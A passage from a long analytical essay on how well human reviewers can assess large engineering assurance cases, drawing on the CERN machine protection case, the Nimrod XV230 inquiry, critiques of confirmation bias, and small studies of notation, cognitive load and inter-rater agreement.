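*A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation* (Rees, Casey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the CERN experts agreed the case represented their system accurately. The project team then used the case to propose 19 performance indicators, such as the number of badly timed beam dumps in a year. CERN's experts considered these reasonable but said that their existing fault analysis system already covered most of them.

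Rees and colleagues take the overlap as confirmation that the case led them to sensible indicators. It also suggests that the system was already well run and had little to gain from them. At a CERN working group in June 2023, one engineer suggested checking the existing indicators against the case, because any mismatch would show where one or the other needed improvement. The minutes, *RAWG meeting 06.06.2023* (2023), record this as a question, not a result. This seems a sensible use of the case, though a more modest one than deciding whether the machine may run.

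### How far the CERN example carries

Viger and colleagues call the cost of the case negligible. It took 91.9 workdays, against about ten years to build the collider and roughly $200 million for the protection system. But almost all of that time went into writing the case, and only 4.5 days went to a senior engineer's review, verification and validation. The total covers four people, so it seems to leave out the five internal reviewers, who would have added 50 workdays if they had worked on it full time for the two weeks. The study gives no hours for the CERN experts either, so we can't tell from it how long a competent review of 506 nodes takes.

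The builders also benefited from earlier work. Millet and colleagues write that the four had no prior knowledge of the system, but Critical Systems Labs (2011) had reviewed its beam monitors for CERN, and Viger and colleagues acknowledge that such work helped. The CERN reviewers had a much greater advantage because they already knew the machine. A regulator's staff would have had to learn about the accelerator and the argument at the same time.

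The study had no comparison group of similar experts who looked for doubts in the twelve documents without the case, and Viger and colleagues say that comparing methods was outside their scope. The three CERN reviewers also co-wrote the study, and the consultancy develops the software the team used to write the case. The ten doubts are still real, but these limitations leave the central claim, that an explicit argument saves the reviewer effort, largely untested.

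Conventional engineering also made the argument easier to follow. The monitors have 80 microseconds to report a problem, the interlock needs at most 120 to pass the message on, and the dumping system needs at most 178 to remove the beam. The total is 378 microseconds, within the limit of 400. This argument has the same structure as the robot's detect, decide and brake argument, and each part has a specification. A learned pedestrian detector has no comparable design document that explains why it will detect a person in a dark coat. The accelerator can also respond to almost any fault by dumping the beam, but a driverless car that stops whenever its perception is uncertain may stop on a level crossing.

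The accelerator's assurance case covers damage from stray beams but leaves out the other main hazard, in which the magnets suddenly lose their superconductivity. It describes a finished, well-documented system, so nobody had to review it again after a software update. Viger and colleagues expect that a team would find doubts less accurately in a system still under development.

It is a little worrying that the 506 nodes include 146 claims and only one assumption. The team may have expressed most assumptions as context or as defeaters, which the method encourages. If not, the reviewers had to find the unstated assumptions themselves.

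### What practitioners report

People who use assurance cases generally like them. Seven of Cheng and colleagues' nine interviewees said that the structure helps developers and assessors communicate. One of the two certifying assessors said of the diagrams, "You can easily build it in your brain", but was referring to seeing the argument "from a high level". The interviewees rated navigating and comprehending large cases, especially graphical ones, as the biggest challenge. Five of the nine recommended adding text and tables to the diagrams. Both assessors found cases written with dedicated software usually easier to review. Millet and colleagues also relied more on searching and collapsing branches as the CERN case grew.

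Diemert and colleagues asked their 19 interviewees how they come to trust a case. All 19 relied on review, and 12 had used defeaters. One of the 12 said that when they first tried doubting their own argument, they found about 25 problems, roughly half of them hard to fix, in a product that had already been through several safety cases. Those earlier cases were also explicit arguments, so writing the argument down had not been enough to reveal the problems.

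Seventeen of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence in a case had benefited their projects. Enthusiasts are probably overrepresented, because the researchers recruited people from their own professional networks. Simon Diemert, the paper's first author, also co-wrote the CERN study and works for the consultancy.

Extra work is the most persistent complaint. Diemert and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Törner and Öhman interviewed ten engineers at three Swedish car companies, who expected safety cases to add to their workload because these would not replace any existing work. In the 2024 interviews, 13 of the 19 participants named additional effort as a barrier to assessing a case thoroughly. Only five described checking, at each step of the argument, whether the lower claims support the higher one, and they usually contrasted this with checking spelling or notation. One participant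 said that doing this for every step of a good-sized GSN case gets "quite labour intensive".

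## The case that review fails for reasons other than size

Several critics of safety cases think reviewers' attitudes and habits matter more than the size of the argument. In their view, reviewers fail mainly because they expect the system to be safe, have little reason to look hard, or never really understood the system. Any of these could spoil the review of even a ten-node case. The engineer who found about 25 problems in a product that already had several safety cases did so after starting to doubt the argument instead of defending it. No report says the engineer had a shorter argument to read.

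### Leveson on confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best known of these critics. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. People who write such an argument are prone to confirmation bias and tend to ignore signs of danger. Leveson recommends that certification of a system should focus on "attempting to show that it is unsafe", a recommendation SCSC quotes in its guidance.

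Reviewers can adopt the bias of the people who wrote the safety case. In *NYTimes* (2014), an email thread on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator ought to be their adversary.

Two reviewers can check the same ten nodes about the delivery robot's brakes in different ways. One reads that the robot comes to rest within 1 metre, opens the test report to see whether it does, and finds a page of stops shorter than 1 metre. The other begins by asking when this robot would fail to stop, and will probably think of rain or ice before opening any document.

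SCSC describes two related biases. Disconfirmation bias is the habit of scrutinising unwelcome evidence while accepting welcome evidence unchecked. The observer-expectancy effect makes people misread data because they expect a certain result. An engineer who expects short stops might dismiss one long stop as a sensor fault and never check whether the sensor was also faulty during the short ones.

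If Leveson is right, cutting a case from 500 nodes to 50 won't help much, because the reviewers will still be looking for the same thing. A clearer case could even make a wrong conclusion easier to believe.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. That doesn't establish how often a biased case gets a dangerous system approved, which is harder to say. In the same email thread, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if the problem is so big, the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation don't "suffer from it in spades". The question is fair, but it assumes that those engineers don't suffer from the bias.

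Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore platforms for the UK's Health and Safety Executive in the 1990s and later helped to design Australia's offshore regulator, objected in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson gives no source for this and that published North Sea data don't support it. He was defending a kind of regime he had helped to build. The data he cites start in the late 1990s, some years after the UK introduced offshore safety cases, so they can't show whether accidents fell as a result, and neither writer has good evidence on this point.

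### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed and reached a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage, where the crew could not reach the fire and no automatic system could put it out. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, documents the main real example of an assurance case that failed.

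The hazard had built up over twenty years, as BAE Systems' predecessor companies fitted the duct in about 1969, added to the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. So the fatal flaw lay in how parts of the aircraft affected one another, and people who worry about overloading reviewers expect them to miss this kind of flaw.

The safety case listed a fire hazard at the duct as Hazard H73, but nobody assessed it properly. Overload was not the reason the reviewers missed it. Haddon-Cave described what each of the three organisations involved had done.

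| Organisation | Its part in the safety case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Customer, and author of the third phase | Gave the project to a relatively junior person, did not read BAE's reports carefully, signed off the work and later rated H73 "Tolerable" |
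| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical handover meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports |

(The two percentages overlap, since H73 was both open and unclassified.)

A reviewer of the Nimrod case only had to go down a list and count to discover that 40% of the hazards were still open. This check belongs to the second of Kelly's four stages, the search for claims with no support, and it takes very little working memory and almost no knowledge of aircraft. The reviewers did not get far enough into the case for its complexity to be the reason they failed.

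### Length, assumption, haste and incentives

The review's executive summary does not name length as a cause of the failure, although length comes first in Haddon-Cave's list of twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave repeated the list in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), and said that reports were often long to justify an invoice and give them a "thud factor". On this account, the length came from the way the Ministry paid for safety cases. The length may have put people off reading them, but a shorter report from the same contractor on the same terms would not necessarily have been better.

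Haddon-Cave gives much more weight to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe. The people involved widely believed that it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case became a matter of ticking boxes. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights the review's description of the work as "archaeological". Those preparing the safety case dug up old design documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe, and did not look for gaps. In November 2004, while the safety case was still under way, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". Nobody acted on it, which fits Leveson's theory well, but could also be explained by nobody being responsible for connecting the rupture with the safety case.

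The role of haste is more puzzling. The case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Yet Haddon-Cave also found that BAE rushed the work and cut corners. He says the work was badly planned, which could explain both findings, but in that case a longer deadline might not have helped.

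Incentives affected everyone involved. The part of the Ministry that supported aircraft in service was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave concluded that safety lost out to financial targets. BAE wanted its customer to accept the work, and it deliberately kept quiet about the open hazards. This silence was not a cognitive bias, and no notation or reading technique would have prevented it, but a customer who read the reports would still have discovered that hazards remained open.

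Nimrod is good evidence that a review can fail badly without overload. It is better evidence about complacency and money than about confirmation bias. It doesn't show that diligent reviewers would have coped with a much larger case, since no diligent reviewer seems to have tried. It is also a single example, famous because people died, and Wilkinson complains that Leveson relies on it too heavily.

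The Nimrod review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, and recommended that the Ministry keep the method in a slimmer form. Haddon-Cave also condemned "paper safety", and said in 2017 that safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security. Critics sometimes overstate the review's criticism of safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and do little to achieve it, and says the Nimrod report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

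### Claims that almost nobody has tested

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins ask whether safety cases face "an impending crisis" of legitimacy because so few people have tested whether they work. All three are at the University of York, where GSN began, and two of them helped write the BIG argument, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

They start from seven claims about assurance cases that Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill extracted from the literature for NASA in 2017:

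1. Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
4. They organise information more effectively than conventional methods.
5. They address modern certification challenges.
6. They offer a more efficient route to certification than other approaches.
7. They give a practical, robust way to establish due diligence.

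Only the fourth and sixth directly concern the reviewer's workload, and neither implies that a reviewer will find a serious flaw in a large case. The second comes closest to implying this, but a comprehensive case could still be impossible to judge.

Habli and colleagues consider the evidence for such claims poor, and describe reports from big projects as little more than "detailed anecdotes". The NASA work relied on interviews and published literature, and the literature contained very little systematic testing. The study Wilkinson puts forward, a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, has a similar weakness because it reviewed perceived benefits. It found good support for the view that the UK's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But that benefit goes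 to the people who write the case.

Researchers haven't established whether safety cases work, but Habli and colleagues point out that the same is true of most other safety activities, because accidents are rare and nobody will pay to certify the same system twice. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that safety cases don't work. Habli and colleagues also think it pointless to test whether safety cases have any effect at all, since a safety case at least costs money that could have gone to another safety activity, such as following a detailed standard for that type of product. It is more useful to compare safety cases with those alternatives.

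The paper proposes that researchers set out, step by step, rival theories of how a safety case changes what people do, and then look for observations that would favour one theory over another. It sketches a study comparing a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires, each for the same airborne software. Researchers would measure how well engineers understood the ways the software could cause harm, then count safety events over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous and clearer argument would make little difference to the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, but would reduce accidents and near misses for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. The paper adds that too much rigour might backfire, because mathematical notation can get in the way of communication. It does not report that anyone has run the study.

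This weakens both sides of the argument about size. One side claims that autonomous systems will overload reviewers, because as the case grows they will lose track of the connections and approve something dangerous. The other claims that good structure keeps a large case reviewable. The CERN project is about the best evidence for the second claim, though it had no comparison group, and the first claim has even less evidence. Both sides should be fairly modest about their claims until someone observes reviewers at work on cases of different sizes.

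### What a count of nodes measures

One difficulty with such a study would be deciding how to measure size. Some of the arithmetic about overload counts nodes, which is the obvious measure, but Graydon and Lehman (2025) give a reason to doubt it in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Their slides are mainly a critique of language models, but one repeats "A Safety Argument is Not a Big Tree" three times, and another shows an aeroplane with a Magritte-style caption saying in French that this is not an aeroplane. They are warning against reification, which means treating an abstraction as a concrete thing.

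Graydon and Lehman, who work at NASA's Langley Research Center, do not discuss node counts, but an objection to them follows easily from their view that "the thinking is the hard part". A node count measures the diagram, which is a drawing of the argument. The argument itself consists of reasons for believing that a particular machine won't hurt anyone, and a reviewer has to understand the machine to judge them.

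The delivery robot's assurance case can become harder to review as it gets shorter. If the developer merges the claims about detecting, deciding and braking into one, supports it with a combined test report and drops the strategy, the case shrinks from ten nodes to five. At ten minutes a node, the estimated reading time falls from 100 minutes to 50, but the reviewer now has to find the three parts of a stop in the report before thinking about any of them. If the developer instead keeps the ten nodes and adds the missing side-claim about the total stopping distance, the estimate rises to 110 minutes, but the review gets easier because the new claim prompts the reviewer to calculate the total.

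Node counts are also a poor guide to an argument's quality. Kelly warned in a 2008 article, which Haddon-Cave recommends, that colourful diagrams give both makers and viewers "a warm sense of over-confidence". Haddon-Cave adds that nobody can judge an argument by its node-count. Their concern is with people who are impressed by a large diagram, but people who are alarmed by one make much the same mistake.

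This is a strong objection to any fixed limit on nodes. It is weaker against the overload claim as a whole, because the more careful version of that claim depends on how many facts a reviewer must consider together, and the dependencies between those facts exist in the machine whether or not anyone diagrams them. Node counts could still be a rough guide to workload when the same people write two cases in the same style. Larger systems are also harder to understand, so if thinking is the hard part of review, autonomy may well give reviewers more of it to do.

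### Challenge as a remedy for bias

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is real. Habli and colleagues call it a credible criticism, but they reject as false the complaint that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) responds to Leveson that a good case must also examine why the system may be unsafe.

One way of doing this is to record doubts in the case itself, as the CERN case does with its 105 defeaters. SCSC suggests that developers could also write an "unsafe case" alongside the safety case, much as a court hears a prosecution and a defence, or argue both sides in one document. It disagrees with Leveson about looking only for danger, because that might replace one bias with another. SCSC also holds that a case has succeeded if it shows that its main claim is unproven, because people need to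 know that, though a company with a launch date may find it hard to see this as a success.

The unsafe case would be more convincing if someone other than the developer wrote it. Kelly observed that safety cases need one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at attacking it, and that the second is too often missing. Replying to Leveson, Wilkinson similarly argues that the British and Australian offshore regimes rely on rigorous challenge by the regulator because of confirmation bias. Wilkinson also thinks their regulators have had better pay and standing than American ones.

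The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser too, so formal independence isn't enough. Haddon-Cave wanted the services or their regulator to write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had heard of the safety case, though ground crew could presumably have contributed what they knew about fuel leaks. But a regulator that owns the case may find it harder to challenge it as an adversary, as Leveson asks, and Haddon-Cave's proposal does not entirely resolve this.

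The UK's Military Aviation Authority now teaches the lessons of Nimrod and of Kelly's article in a chapter of its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*. SCSC thinks that education and process can at least partly prevent cognitive bias. It seems unwise to promise more than that, because people don't notice their own biases.

### How size can make bias worse

These remedies bring back the problem of size, because every recorded doubt needs an answer and the reviewer has to read both. A full unsafe case might come close to doubling the material. Haddon-Cave, however, wanted cases to be succinct and "document-lite", and told the nuclear engineers about GSN diagrams yards long, barely held up by Blu-Tack. Following all this advice means fitting more objections into fewer pages.

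Bias can also have more effect on the review of a large case. A reviewer with one 40-hour week for a case that takes 84 hours to read has to skip more than half of it. If the reviewer already believes the system is safe, checking the format and sampling some familiar sections will feel like enough. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. He suggested that they lacked skill or thought a compliance check was all anyone wanted. A larger case would make a compliance check even more tempting.

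The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation describes several such problems in its guide for inspectors, drawing on cases it has assessed. Some main documents contain so much detail that readers can't readily find the important claims. Companies sometimes assemble a large case from many documents, approve each one separately and then assume that the whole is sound. Under that system, both colleagues who missed the robot's wet paving would have signed in good conscience. Another problem is that later sections can treat an earlier assumption as established. For example, an early section may contain the unsupported assumption that two safety systems are far enough apart for a fire not to reach both. A1 is easy to recognise as an assumption in the robot's ten nodes. Three hundred pages into a longer case, a reader who remembers "2 metres" may well have forgotten where it came from, and a reader who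 expects the robot to be safe has no reason to check.

This is a plausible account from a regulator with long experience, but the guide has no figures for how common these problems are or how much of the trouble comes from size. To separate the two influences, researchers could plant the same flaw in a short and a long version of a case, then tell half the reviewers of each version that the system had a clean record and the other half that it had injured someone. If only length mattered, reviewers of the long version would miss the flaw more often, whatever they had been told. If Leveson's account were enough, only what reviewers had been told would affect how often they missed it. If size makes bias worse, the longer version would increase misses most among reviewers who believed the record was clean.

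## How well people understand and judge assurance arguments

No published study seems to have measured cognitive load while people reviewed an assurance case, whether by workload questionnaire, secondary task or eye tracking. Interviewers have asked engineers how laborious the work is, but the overload argument is about cognitive load, so the missing measurements matter. Researchers have run a few small studies of assurance arguments and rather more experiments on similar documents.

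### How researchers measure load

The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, frustration and performance. In the full version, they also choose which scale in each of the fifteen possible pairs contributed more to the workload, and the researcher uses these choices to weight the ratings. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, note that researchers often skip this step. In the paper's online study, the full version was slightly more taxing to fill in, mainly because people found the procedure frustrating.

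A questionnaire can only record what people notice about themselves. *How Do We Read Formal Claims?* tracked the eyes of 34 students working with proofs about algorithms and found that their self-reports were inaccurate. *Looking beyond self-reported cognitive load* (2023) criticises design research for relying too much on self-reports and seldom measuring physical signs of load, such as heart rate and pupil diameter. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, so researchers have to keep the lighting steady.

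An eye tracker also records where people look and for how long. With the delivery robot, it could show whether, after reaching the braking claim, a reviewer looked back at the context node that mentions wet pavements. A secondary task measures spare mental capacity. The reviewer might press a key whenever a tone sounds, and slower presses would suggest that the review was taking up more of their attention.

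Too little workload can impair a review, as can too much. NASA's *Cognitive Workload* (2023), a technical brief for designers, associates high workload with more errors and narrower attention, and low workload with boredom and inattention. A reviewer whose attention has narrowed to the brakes could easily miss the wet-pavement flaw. Boredom is presumably the greater danger in a case with 500 similar hazards.

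The nearest thing to a measurement of load during review comes from a study of i*, a notation for diagrams of what people and organisations want from a system. *On the Impact of Semantic Transparency* (2025) compared the standard symbols with a set whose appearance suggests their meaning, using understanding and reviewing tasks done by 57 novices. It found no evidence that the new symbols improved accuracy or speed, and participants rated the tasks about equally easy with either set. But eye tracking showed significantly less visual effort with the new symbols, so a notation can apparently make reading less work without readers noticing or giving better answers.

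### Two readers and three safety cases

The best direct evidence on how well people find flaws in assurance arguments is twenty years old and comes from two readers. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues chose three published safety cases that people without expert knowledge of the subject could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately, highlighted any reasoning they thought faulty and noted why. They then pooled their notes and agreed which described real fallacies.

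One case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. Another was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all of Europe's airspace. The third was an argument that a layer of Swiss clay could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years.

| Safety case | What they read | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
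| Vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(Reviewer A reported a third fallacy in the waste case, but the two later agreed that the reasoning was valid.)

Only eight of the 45 fallacies were caught by both reviewers. In the vertical separation case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were the same bad inference repeated through the argument. Reviewer B flagged all 15, while Reviewer A flagged the first few and then decided to ignore the rest. If the repeated inference counts once, the case has 15 different fallacies, of which A found twelve and B found four. The repeated inference was the only one they both found.

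Many of the faults in this case involved evidence that didn't support the claim above it. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. Three of the four premises beneath it were only that parts of the training had a specification.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, B caught four of the ten fallacies that A found, or 40%. If B also caught 40% of all the fallacies in the argument, then since B found eight, the argument contains about 20, six more than the two reviewers found between them. This calculation, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that every fallacy was equally easy for B to spot. That is doubtful here, because A reported four red herrings (irrelevant premises) and B reported none, so they were probably looking for somewhat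 different things.

Reviewers A and B did both catch the flaw most like the wet-pavement example. The whole-airspace study presented two arguments that the airspace was safe, and both reviewers noted that neither argument considered how neighbouring regions affect each other, for instance when one controller hands an aircraft over to the next. This is mildly encouraging for human review, though the diagrams filled only two pages, so the facts the reviewers had to connect were never far apart.

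The number of fallacies found didn't increase with length. The reviewers found 14 in the two-page diagrams and two in the 22-page text, which both thought the most convincing of the three arguments. The text may have been a better argument, or its faults may have been harder to spot in prose than they would have been in a diagram. The study can't rule out the second explanation, because nobody knew in advance how many faults there were to find.

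Greenwell and colleagues judged the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe, and they didn't set out to measure agreement. They planned controlled trials to test whether a list of 33 common types of fallacy would help students and professional engineers find fallacies. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon later reviewed what was known about reviewers overlooking fallacies and cited only these two readers. Graydon adds that perfect agreement is too much to expect, since a single bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies.

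When two reviewers find mostly different fallacies, relying on one is risky and adding a second is very useful. In the vertical separation case, reviewer A alone would have missed 3 of the 15 different fallacies, and reviewer B alone would have missed 11.

### Diagrams against prose

Defenders of GSN say a diagram makes an argument easier to follow. The obvious test is to give some people the diagram and others the same argument in prose, then compare how well the two groups understand it. Holloway wrote in *Safety Case Notations* (2008) that apparently nobody had done an adequate experiment of this kind, and none seems to have appeared since.

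Holloway, a NASA engineer who finds GSN diagrams hard to work with, rewrote one small GSN argument in five kinds of text, including ordinary prose, a two-column proof like those in school geometry, and a format based on the programming language LISP. Holloway expected the safety community to settle on text eventually, because lawyers and philosophers mostly write their arguments as prose. Holloway, who also worked on the fallacy study, points out that its clearest safety case was the one in prose. This is weak evidence, because the study covered only three cases and the other two were preliminary.

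One difficulty is deciding what counts as a good result. Holloway asks whether it is worse for an argument to leave readers unconvinced of something true or to convince them of something false. For the delivery robot, the first mistake delays a product and the second could injure someone. An experiment that only tested whether people understood the argument would not distinguish these mistakes, since a reader can understand a bad argument and still believe it.

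Experiments on assurance notations have mostly tested how well people write assurance cases. In *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, Selviandro (2021) designed symbols for the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an international standard for representing assurance cases as data, and compared how accurately and quickly participants built cases with these symbols and with GSN. Experienced users found the new symbols more intuitive. The thesis lists a larger experiment with more complex examples as future work. Building a case shows that someone can choose the right symbol, but a reviewer also has to notice when a necessary claim is missing.

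Hobbs also ran an experiment on whether the notation influences how people structure a safety argument when they write one. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other machines, says there is some evidence that GSN leads analysts into confirmation bias. That would give reviewers a reason to distrust the author's selection of evidence, but it doesn't show that reading a GSN diagram biases the reviewer too.

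### One symbol with several meanings

Reviewers may also disagree about what the symbols mean. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, compared the main definitions of GSN's context node and found that they let a reader treat the node as a claim about how the system will operate, an explanation of a term in the argument, or a pointer to a document with more details. Of these, a reviewer has to check only the claim.

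The delivery robot's context node, C1, mentions town-centre pavements and speeds of up to 6 km/h. Suppose one reviewer looks at the top of the case and reads C1 as a statement of what the case covers, which needs no verification. Another reviewer looks at the braking claim and reads C1 as a fact that somebody has already confirmed. If the robot goes faster than 6 km/h downhill, neither will find out. Graydon gives a similar example in which each reviewer leaves it to the other to check that a list of hazards is complete, and the system goes into service with a significant hazard unaddressed.

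Graydon recommends using context nodes only to explain terms and stating anything that needs checking as a claim. This seems sensible, but it is based on an analysis of definitions and published examples, which doesn't show how often engineers misread the symbol. A researcher could find out fairly easily by asking 30 reviewers what C1 commits the developer to and counting the different answers.

### Experiments on similar documents

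Engineers have to interpret long safety standards, much as reviewers interpret an assurance case. In a pilot experiment, de la Vara, Marin and colleagues (2016) compared the text of standards with UML object diagrams, which software engineers use to show items and the links between them. Some results favoured the diagrams and others did not. The group's main experiment, with 16 students, found no significant difference in understanding. With so few participants, it would probably have detected only a large difference, so one format may still be better than the other.

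Security risk assessments are closer to assurance cases, because they connect threats, weaknesses and safeguards. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi tested 61 professionals with an average of nine years' experience to compare tables, icon-based diagrams, and UML-style diagrams with text labels. They scored the answers for recall, the share of the correct items that a person found, and precision, the share of a person's items that were correct. If a question has five correct items and someone lists four, three of them correct, their recall is 60% and their precision is 75%.

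Tables did best on both measures, and diagrams with text labels did better than those with icons. Earlier experiments with students had also favoured tables. In two studies with 69 and 83 participants, Labunets, Massacci, Paci and colleagues found that tables led to more precise and complete answers (*Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, 2017). They explain this with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do best when the format of the information suits the task. Tables are good for looking things up, which most of these questions required.

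Another experiment compared graphical notes about security risks with the same notes written as text (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019, *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*). The notes were added to sequence diagrams, which show the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. The two groups understood the diagrams equally well, but the group with graphical notes spent 23% less time on each task.

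These experiments don't show that either pictures or words work better in general. They also don't quite match the comparison safety engineers argue about, because a GSN diagram is made of boxes of text.

### How often two experts agree

One test of a workable review is whether competent reviewers reach the same verdict. The only agreement figures for assurance cases seem to come from *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), which analyses two safety experts' ratings of doubts that a language model had proposed. The ratings covered two cases, the 317-node adaptive cruise control case and the 506-node CERN case.

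The experts marked each doubt on what the flaw was, where in the case it lay and why it mattered. Each part got 0 if it was missing or broke the rules, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. For example, one doubt was that the CERN system relied totally on its beam monitors. It got 2 for "what" and "where" but only 1 for "why", because the reason given, that the monitors might fail, was generic.

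Two people who both give high marks will often agree by luck, so researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Part of the doubt | Cruise control (75 doubts) | CERN (97 doubts) |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.383 | 0.167 |
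| Where it lies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

By the usual labels, these values range from below chance to moderate agreement. The experts agreed most about "where" in both cases, probably because whether a doubt names a particular claim is closer to a matter of fact.

The negative kappa means that the two experts agreed slightly less often than would be expected by chance. They gave the same "why" mark to 42 of the 75 cruise control doubts (56%). One expert gave the top mark to 55 of the doubts (73%) and the other gave it to 50 (67%). If they had assigned marks at random in these proportions, both would have given the top mark to about 49% of the doubts, a 1 to about 8%, and a 0 to almost none. Chance agreement is therefore about 57%, and kappa is (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02.

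Kappa understates how well the experts agreed. When two people both use the same mark most of the time, chance agreement is high, so even a good number of matches gives a low kappa. If each expert had used the three marks equally often, chance agreement would have been 33%, and the same 42 matches would have given a kappa of 0.34. With the marks as uneven as they were, the experts would have needed to match on about 62 of the 75 doubts to reach 0.6.

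The disagreements were also mild. Each expert gave only one 0 for "why", so at least 31 of the 33 mismatches were between a 1 and a 2. In those cases the experts disagreed about whether a reason was specific enough, which the scoring rules leave largely to judgement. This form of kappa gives such a mismatch the same weight as one between 0 and 2.

Still, the experts disagreed on 44% of the doubts, even though in practice they were choosing between two marks. Rohlinger and colleagues take the figures as evidence that manual rating is subjective and needs an automated alternative. Clearer scoring rules might also help, as might letting the experts discuss a few examples first.

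The table can't show whether a case's size affects how much experts agree, because it covers only one pair of experts and two cases, which also differ in subject and in the doubts proposed. In the larger case, the experts agreed less about "what" and "where" but more about "why".

Rating proposed doubts one at a time is also much narrower than judging a whole case. Two experts could disagree about half the doubts and still both reject the delivery robot because it can't stop in the rain, or agree on every doubt but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Graydon suggests measuring agreement about whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient. If many assessors gave very different answers, at least some of them would have to be wrong, but similar answers could all be right or all be wrong.

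### From small studies to large cases

Most of these experiments used students or novices. This may matter less than it seems for comparing formats, since tables did best in the security risk experiments with students and again with professionals. It matters more for measuring how much a reviewer can cope with. Expertise reduces load, so a student's limit on a diagram of brakes is a poor guide to a brake engineer's. But experience may not help with every part of the work. Among the 34 students who read proofs, preparation was a poor predictor of how well they did.

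The nine pages of GSN in the fallacy study are far shorter than a case like CERN's, which has 506 nodes. That many nodes can't fit on a screen at a readable size, so the reviewer has to search, scroll and remember what was on the previous page. Diagrams could lose some of their advantage over tables at this size, because following a line across many pages is tedious. The advantage could also grow, because the structure of an argument is hard to see in a table with 500 rows. The small experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

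The type of task is probably a bigger obstacle. In comprehension tests, readers usually look for facts that are stated on the page. The early stages of a review are similar, so the results are a fairly good reason to give reviewers a table alongside the diagram. With the robot's ten nodes in a table, anyone could find the speed limit in seconds, but nothing in the table would prompt them to ask whether the brake tests covered rain. The fallacy study is closer to this part of a review because its readers had to find faults that nobody had pointed out.

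Any saving in reading time would also be smaller in a real review. Suppose someone reviewing the air traffic control case spends 40 hours on the argument and 400 hours on the 400 documents it cites. If a better notation cut the time spent on the argument by 23%, the reviewer would save about nine hours out of 440, or 2%.

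## Whether modules, summaries and templates lower the load

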